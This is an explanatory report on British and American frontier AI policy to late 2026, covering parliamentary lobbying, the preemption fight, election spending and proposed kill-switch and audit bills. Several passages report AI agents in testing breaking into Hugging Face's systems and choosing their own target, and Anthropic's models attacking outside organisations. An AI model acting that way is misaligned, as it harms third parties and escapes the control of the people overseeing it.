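Britain urged other governments to take catastrophic AI risk seriously before the EU had finished its AI Act, but by early December 2026 Parliament had passed no law on frontier models. In November 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test frontier models, and leading companies agreed to cooperate voluntarily. Sunak did not propose a bill because, he said, he would not rush to regulate something that nobody fully understood. That difficulty is one half of Collingridge's dilemma.

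The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour then won a majority of more than 170 seats, so it could have passed such a law without other parties' votes. But in the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which would take at least another year.

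Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). In October, the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and what risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. In its account of his appearance, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promises a cabinet committee on AI, an international agreement and a law on cyber security, but doesn't mention a bill on frontier models. Burnham clearly accepts the concern, so the government is delaying a bill rather than denying the risk.

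### What the briefers heard

ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament and about three full-time staff for the work. Its staff sent cold emails, followed up persistently, and offered a 45-minute briefing on the risk of extinction. After the briefing, they asked the member to sign a public statement. García Martínez, one of the briefers, describes the first few months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. About a third of the people she met were MPs, about a third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

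She found that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for basic tasks such as getting help with a speech. Hardly anyone in these offices could study the subject, because an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. One staff member thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Others were defeatist, and asked how Parliament could manage AI when it had not even got videos of suicides off the internet.

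The word "extinction" was another obstacle. People in Parliament who saw the statement early on warned ControlAI that no politician would sign it. It was also unclear what parliamentarians should do next. One interrupted a briefing to ask what a single member could do about the risk, since simply knowing about it would not help.

These explanations fit what Hatz and colleagues heard from American local officials, most of whom did not feel they knew enough to make decisions about AI. But the explanations come from an advocate, and a member who found the subject ridiculous would probably have claimed to be too busy. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Lack of time also partly reflects priorities, because members find time for subjects that many constituents write to them about.

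She therefore preferred to judge the briefings by what members did afterwards. By May 2025, about one in three of the members she had met had signed.

### What the signatures show

The fullest account of the campaign is an evaluation co-written by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community. ControlAI staff helped found that group, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The evaluation declares this conflict of interest and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. Its figures on the campaign come from ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, website and staff.

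By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months and more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed. 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the members who did not already support the campaign when they met the briefers signed. That is an impressive rate for a cold approach, but it excludes everyone who ignored the emails, and people who accept a briefing on extinction are presumably more open to the idea. Even if all 160 meetings had been with members who had not yet signed, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures, so many people must have signed without a meeting or before it began.

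The rate also rose over time, from a third to almost half. The briefers may have improved with practice. Signing also became safer as the list grew, since a member who privately agreed but feared looking foolish could point to a hundred colleagues who had signed. Kuran and Sunstein describe the same process in public alarms, where people speak up once enough others have.

The evaluation puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which looks too high. Westminster has 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, so its 93 signatories were between 6% and 7% of its members. The higher figure seems to come from counting signatories from the devolved legislatures but leaving those legislatures out of the total.

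The evaluation also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any of them. The number of MPs matters most for legislation, because the Commons can usually override the Lords. The table uses the evaluation's figures for campaigns that report MPs' signatures over a clear period, and assumes half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are MPs.

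| Campaign | What MPs signed | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | Support for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Motion for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

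On this measure ControlAI did about as well as Zero Hour and much worse than the Big Ask and the People's Pledge. The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, which started with a subject that most members had never considered. The Big Ask had 120 to 150 staff and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and signing a parliamentary motion commits an MP to very little. The People's Pledge took up a cause that 61% of the public already supported. Still, ControlAI's lead in the evaluation depends on counting peers and devolved members, who have no vote in the House of Commons.

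The statement's wording limits what a signature shows about a legislator's views. It begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company executives have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could support that last part simply by agreeing with the party's manifesto. The statement does not call for a ban on superintelligence, so ControlAI cannot fairly count the 125 signatories as supporters of one.

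People in Parliament had said that politicians would not publicly associate themselves with the subject. A signature shows that a politician is willing to do so, but not how much they care or whether they would defy their party in a vote. The evaluation credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill. These are better evidence of commitment because they took members' time.

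### Whom ministers meet

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, the AI industry and its supporters were meeting ministers. The same evaluation counted 530 such meetings on AI in official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The science and technology department accounted for 314 of the 530, or about five a week. In that department's meetings on AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by everyone outside the industry combined.

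The totals are not quite consistent. If outsiders had 28 meetings, a ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies about 244 for industry, not 314, so the evaluation probably uses more than one definition. Even with 244, the imbalance would be very large.

The evaluation describes 530 as a lower bound, because companies also talk to special advisers, officials and individual MPs without any public record. It also acknowledges that the comparison with ControlAI is inexact, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers. The meetings are not evidence of undue influence, because ministers are supposed to meet the businesses they deal with. Many of the meetings may have been about investment or data centres rather than safety. Given the count, ministers probably heard the industry's concerns in far more detail than anyone else's, but the count cannot show that this is why they delayed the bill.

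### An emergency power and a ban

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add an emergency power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His proposal, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have let the government make regulations allowing a minister to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. It had eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

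The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that this had created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and a company could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Every six months, the government would have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

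This proposal was safety regulation, because it would have left companies free to develop AI and let the government intervene in an emergency. But it would have applied only to systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not have covered the agents that OpenAI was still testing when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The British government also has no power to switch off a data centre in the United States.

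MPs debated NC12 with many other proposals on 16 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted on only three amendments that day, and rejected one on dependence on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill does not seem to include the shutdown power. In October an executive at the security company Okta was still asking the government to consider kill switches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

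Sobel's next proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, went much further. ControlAI drafted it, and Sobel introduced it a few weeks before Senator Sanders was due to introduce his own ban in Washington. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligent AI a crime, with large fines or imprisonment as possible penalties. It would also restrict work on precursors and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

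The bill defines the forbidden systems by the damage they could do to British security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. This avoids the weaknesses of a fixed compute threshold. But a developer may not know whether a system has such an ability until after building it, which makes the criminal ban hard to obey. The bill would therefore have to rely mainly on its restrictions on precursors.

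### Why backbench support rarely becomes law

Sobel introduced his bill under the ten-minute rule, the only procedure that lets MPs give a speech when they introduce a bill. It gets a subject discussed at a busy time of day, but the bill then goes to the back of a queue. The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for bills from members outside the government, and bills from 20 members drawn in a ballot go first. When time runs out on a Friday, a bill further down the list can advance only if nobody present objects, so a single objection from a government whip can stop it.

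An amendment to a government bill avoids the queue, but the government can still use its majority to defeat it. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs were about 7% of the Commons, and some of them were Labour members who would have to defy their whips. Most will do that only on an issue they or their voters care about a great deal.

Backbenchers usually succeed when a government takes over their idea. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005, a climate bill was in the government's programme 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. By then 64% of MPs had signed the campaign's motion, and the two main parties were competing to look green, so ministers stood to gain from acting. No party has yet competed for votes on frontier AI in that way.

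The Lords have given ministers more trouble than their limited powers would suggest, because the government has less control over their timetable. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments to the cyber bill from Lord Tarassenko, who wanted to give the AI Security Institute (the renamed body that Sunak founded) statutory powers, and from Lord Birt, who wanted a single cyber regulator, an idea the government was rejecting. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment only to find out whether the bill covered chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

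Committees can also press ministers, though the government only has to reply to them. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights in general. A bill that broad would attract many more opponents than one limited to a few developers, as ministers had found when they tried to include copyright.

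In November the Commons committee on business and science called for an AI safety and security bill in the next session, which would be closer to Labour's original promise. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's report. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that each company set its own standard and judged its own compliance. The committee wants a regulator that can order independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, and block releases. The proposed rules would apply during development, which would avoid the doubt over whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models.

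### The government's reasons for waiting

Ministers say they have not ruled out a law. "We will legislate wherever necessary," said the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a speech at Imperial College London in October, but he added that Britain would not "look to law alone". He argues in the published text, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that laws achieve little if the state lacks the expertise to enforce them. His example is the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors after earlier laws to protect children in mills had failed.

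The example works better as an argument for legislation. Those inspectors could enter a mill because the Factory Act of 1833 gave them the right, whereas the AI Security Institute can examine a model only if the developer agrees. Britain has much of the expertise that Narayan wants, with more than a hundred technical specialists at the institute. The EU has legal power over developers but had 36 people to evaluate their models in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration temporarily stopped testing bodies outside the United States from examining models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute could not have overridden that restriction, but it could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain.

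Narayan also argues that no country can deal with these risks alone, because companies release capable models openly and anyone can download them. Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate what he calls a Manchester Compact. It would commit governments to keeping AI under human control, making developers open about risks and incidents, letting independent experts check developers' work, and preventing bad actors from using AI. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that he hopes leaders will ratify it in November 2027. Burnham has also acknowledged that the present approach may not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

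An international agreement would protect Britain better than a national law, but waiting for one would not stop Britain from requiring testing or incident reports, as the EU and California did in part. Britain's dependence on foreign models is probably a stronger reason for caution. The rules would apply mainly to American companies, so few British voters would bear the cost directly, but those companies could respond by keeping their best models out of the country.

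Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, and she blames regulation. But Britain has no AI act, and its rate is only four percentage points lower than the EU's. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the EU's AI Act.

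Smith was objecting to a clause that the government had just proposed as an amendment to the cyber bill. The clause could make the developer of a model that an energy company or data centre uses a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to run tests, and penalise it for refusing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose more modestly, as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing a repeat.

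The government tabled the clause on 19 October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events, since ministers used a bill already before Parliament instead of starting a new one. The briefings may have made them more willing to act, but the timing suggests the attack mattered more. Smith complains that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, which is a fair objection to powers this broad.

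The cyber bill had not become law by 1 December. If it passes with the clause intact, ministers will have to consult the industry and write further regulations.

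## The attempt in Washington to stop states from regulating AI

British ministers could delay a law on frontier models by not introducing one. In the United States, inaction by Congress was not enough to prevent regulation, because the states were passing AI laws of their own. Companies and politicians who wanted few rules had to persuade Congress to override the states. They tried twice in 2025 and failed both times, and by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

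### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's 2025 budget bill, in a section about modernising the federal government's computers. The text, quoted in Sullivan's *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025), would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It would have blocked existing laws as well as new ones, and was worded broadly enough to cover software used in hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists narrow exceptions, including one for laws that apply to everybody. The moratorium included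 no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The vote is poor evidence of members' views on AI, because the bill also covered taxes, immigration and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the moratorium.

Republicans were using the special budget procedure to avoid needing 60 votes in the Senate, but that procedure does not cover a plain ban on state laws. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money, so that states that regulated AI would lose subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. The bill added only $500 million for these subsidies, but opponents warned that the wording endangered the whole $42 billion broadband programme, according to Axios' *How advocates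 killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

This gave governors of both parties a reason to object. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with organisations including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a letter against the moratorium. Wilson's theory predicts that people who each benefit a little from regulation will organise badly, and most of the public did organise badly. But the moratorium would also have taken power from state officials, who were already organised and knew how to reach their senators.

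Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and protected some child safety laws and a Tennessee law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. Critics pointed out that even those laws could lose their protection if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn withdrew within a day. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she told the Senate that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and said the states had passed the laws that Congress had not.

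After four in the morning on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had lost. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz's claim that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

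Catastrophic risk played little part in the debate. Senators talked about children, musicians, robocalls and faked images. A mother whose son had killed himself after using a chatbot wrote to them. The coalition that preserved states' ability to pass frontier AI laws was mostly defending other laws. California had not yet passed SB 53, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

### The defence bill and the order against state laws

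In November 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. By then the frontier laws were a direct target. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the two men wanted to stop regulation emerging in New York and California. On 2 December, Scalise gave up, saying the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

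Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Only Congress can displace a state's AI law by statute, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding cuts. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to list "onerous" ones within 90 days (Federal Register, 2025). States with listed laws would lose some of their remaining broadband funds. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law that spared state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI. These exceptions addressed several of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, but the order made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

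By May 2026 the order's task force existed, but the commerce department's list and two other steps had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Federal pressure may still have had some effect in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

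### The March framework and Executive Order 14409

In March 2026, Trump's advisers published the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws to protect children. The framework opposes any new federal body to regulate AI. Its main provision on frontier models is that national security agencies should understand what the models can do and plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers.

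House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once. Some Democrats rejected it, including Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who said it would leave the industry as "the Wild West", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, but that plan did not produce a law either.

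Soon afterwards the administration considered a much stricter policy. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how quickly AI might exploit flaws in software, and in May officials discussed requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of new drugs. An official draft instead made the government's screening voluntary, but Trump still postponed the signing ceremony hours before it was due, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

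He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order sets up a secret test of models' ability to attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A clause in the order's section on frontier models stops officials from using that section to require a licence or permit, but it does not stop Congress from requiring one by law.

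### The case for restraint

Sam Altman told Cruz in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to withdraw from states where complying is too difficult. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* warned that almost 1,000 more state AI bills were pending, in addition to the nearly 100 laws already in force.

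This argument is strong for laws on chatbots or hiring, which affect thousands of companies and differ widely between states. It is much weaker for frontier AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois copied much of the text of theirs from one another, and the main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. These laws could still diverge, and Illinois has already added an audit requirement.

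The second argument for preemption is that state rules will slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Order 14365 describes the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Whether a state rule would help China catch up depends on what the rule requires. A licence that delayed every new model by six months could make a company lose its lead. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow safety plans of a kind that the leading ones already had, so China probably gains little from it.

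Advocates of regulatory restraint also point out that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and that experts' estimates of the risk are guesses. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest version of this case. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In their view, new AI methods may arrive quickly, but hospitals, banks and governments will adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society will have time to notice harms and respond. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those developers' security. They would rather strengthen the defences of likely targets, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws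 before attackers exploit them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better against licensing than for preemption. Governments must be free to act if they are to address harms as they appear, and a ten-year moratorium would have denied states that freedom. They also want better evidence about AI's failures, and incident reports like those SB 53 requires would help provide it.

### Preemption without a federal standard

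Critics of preemption reply that it would leave the most important subjects without any rules. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium offered "nothing in return at the federal level". The March framework offered a little more, but Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* notes that the framework's only obligations on developers would be to protect children, and that it would not require safety evaluations of frontier models before release.

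Supporters of preemption answer that companies would still be subject to general laws on negligence, defective products and fraud. Just Security calls this a bait-and-switch, because companies tell legislators that existing law is good enough, then tell courts that it doesn't cover AI when somebody sues them. Chatbot developers facing lawsuits over suicides have argued that a chatbot is a service and therefore outside product liability law, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. Liability also does too little to deter catastrophes, as Jonathan Wiener described.

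The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Nobody died, and the people involved could investigate and strengthen their defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But slow adoption gave no protection, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing, before any customer had used them. Order 14409, which Trump had signed the month before, also did little about this problem. It invites developers to share models before release, but the danger came from the agents' actions during OpenAI's own tests. The order also directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but hacking offences generally require intent, which is hard to prove when the agents chose the target themselves.

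The incident doesn't vindicate the state laws, because California's was already in force and it is unclear whether it required OpenAI to report the attack. A law could close that gap by covering dangerous behaviour during testing, and Congress could apply such a law to every developer in the country. Supporters of a single national standard can therefore cite the attack too, provided that their standard would impose some rules on developers.

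### Who paid for the campaign

Companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, about seven times its 2023 figure, and Meta reported more than $24 million. The reports list the subjects each company lobbied on but not the amount spent on each, so they don't show how much went toward preemption. Meta, for example, also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety.

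The election money is easier to trace. Most of it passed through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future, which supports a single national framework for AI. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, responded with a network called Public First (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta started a third fund, partly to fight state regulation.

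The amounts raised come from election filings that Scripps News reviewed for *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, published before the November vote. The other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figure for Public First's spending was reported by the group itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
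|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

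Both sides had money from AI companies or the people who run them, so this was partly a contest between OpenAI's president and Anthropic. Neither network was the year's biggest spender. A cryptocurrency industry fund spent $166 million, and Musk spent more than $445 million.

Three of the candidates had written major state AI laws. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, and he lost his Democratic primary in June. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won seats in the House with Public First's help.

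### What the spending did and did not achieve

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often, but that doesn't show its money worked better. It put most of its money behind candidates already expected to win, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites reporting by WIRED. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Leading the Future and a closely linked fund spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so her defeat may have had little to do with AI.

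The Bores race is the best evidence of the power of money, but it is still doubtful. Public First spent $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent to defeat him. The attacks may have hurt him anyway, or he may have lost for reasons unrelated to either fund, and there is no way to test which.

Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee his support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, did not mention AI directly, so his voters can hardly have given him a mandate on it.

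The spending could have its largest effect on legislators it didn't target. One who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no filing would show it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks the purpose was intimidation. The campaign also caused problems for its backers. After Bores lost, OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a further donation of $25 million.

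Political spending did not secure federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025. The Senate rejected the moratorium before Leading the Future existed, and the attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed when the fund already had over $100 million. But blocking a federal safety law is easier for a lobby than passing preemption, since it needs the support of only one chamber, 41 senators or the President.

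### Why preemption became the price of a federal safety law

The same arithmetic explains why nearly every serious proposal for federal safety rules includes some preemption of state law. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so a bill needs at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Republicans and AI companies have little reason to accept federal rules on top of state ones, but they want relief from state laws, and they want it more with each new law a state passes.

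The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 shows what such a bargain might contain. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI but could still regulate how it is used. In return, large frontier developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both the audit rules and the limit on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

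This trade is attractive to someone mainly worried about catastrophe. Illinois will require audits only once a year, starting in 2028, and no state's frontier AI law allows fines of $1 million a day against a developer. States would lose the chance to pass stricter laws, but their governors have so far insisted on mild ones. The harm from a pathogen or a rogue agent would also spread beyond one state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government is responsible for catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

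But he rejects the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel Keith covered. If a new danger appeared in the second year, states could not respond, and Congress might take too long. Opponents also have reason to doubt enforcement. The federal office in charge would answer to a President who has called the alarm about AI a hoax, and state attorneys general could not act in its place. Advocates who care most about children or discrimination would gain less from audits of frontier models, and they worry about how courts would distinguish building an AI system from using it.

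Many opponents would accept a federal law that set a minimum and let states go further. The California Attorney General calls this "a floor, not a ceiling", and Trahan has since moved towards it. But such a law would give companies little of what they wanted, because each state could still set its own stricter rules. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested at the same panel that Congress match the strongest protections states have already passed. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies could get something close to a national standard without a ban on state laws.

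## The US Congress after the AI security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked outside organisations during tests. Over the following months, leading developers paused some of their training. These events fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By early December, however, Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier models.

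The attacks may not have been frightening enough to make Congress act. In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun safety law in decades, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nobody died in the AI incidents, and the victims were organisations that few voters had heard of. Congress's inaction in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to a deadly AI incident.

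### Four bills

As Birkland's account would predict, most of the main bills predated the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in 2025. Roll Call reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were building on a bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but it came from a draft they had published in June. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. They presented it as a response to such dangers, though two days is little time to write a bill and California's legislature had voted for a shutdown requirement in 2024.

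| Bill | What developers would have to do | What the government could do | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan), as introduced | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, undergo independent audits | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce |
| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | Design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | Block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court | In dispute |
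| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Undergo federal testing | Test advanced models and evaluate risks such as loss of control | Energy |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Be able to slow or shut down a system, and report incidents within 15 days | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Homeland Security |

The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the duties increase with the developer's size. The act's emergency orders would go beyond any state law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that under these orders the commerce secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

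But the secretary probably could not have used this power against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The June draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Broadband Breakfast. An official watching the attack would have had to conclude that harm on that scale was imminent.

The AI Kill Switch Act fits the attack even less well. NDTV's *AI 'Kill Switch' Bill Floated by US House Lawmakers* reports that it would let homeland security officials intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, which seems to describe the attack. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. The bill also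 covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, whereas a model still in testing has earned nothing.

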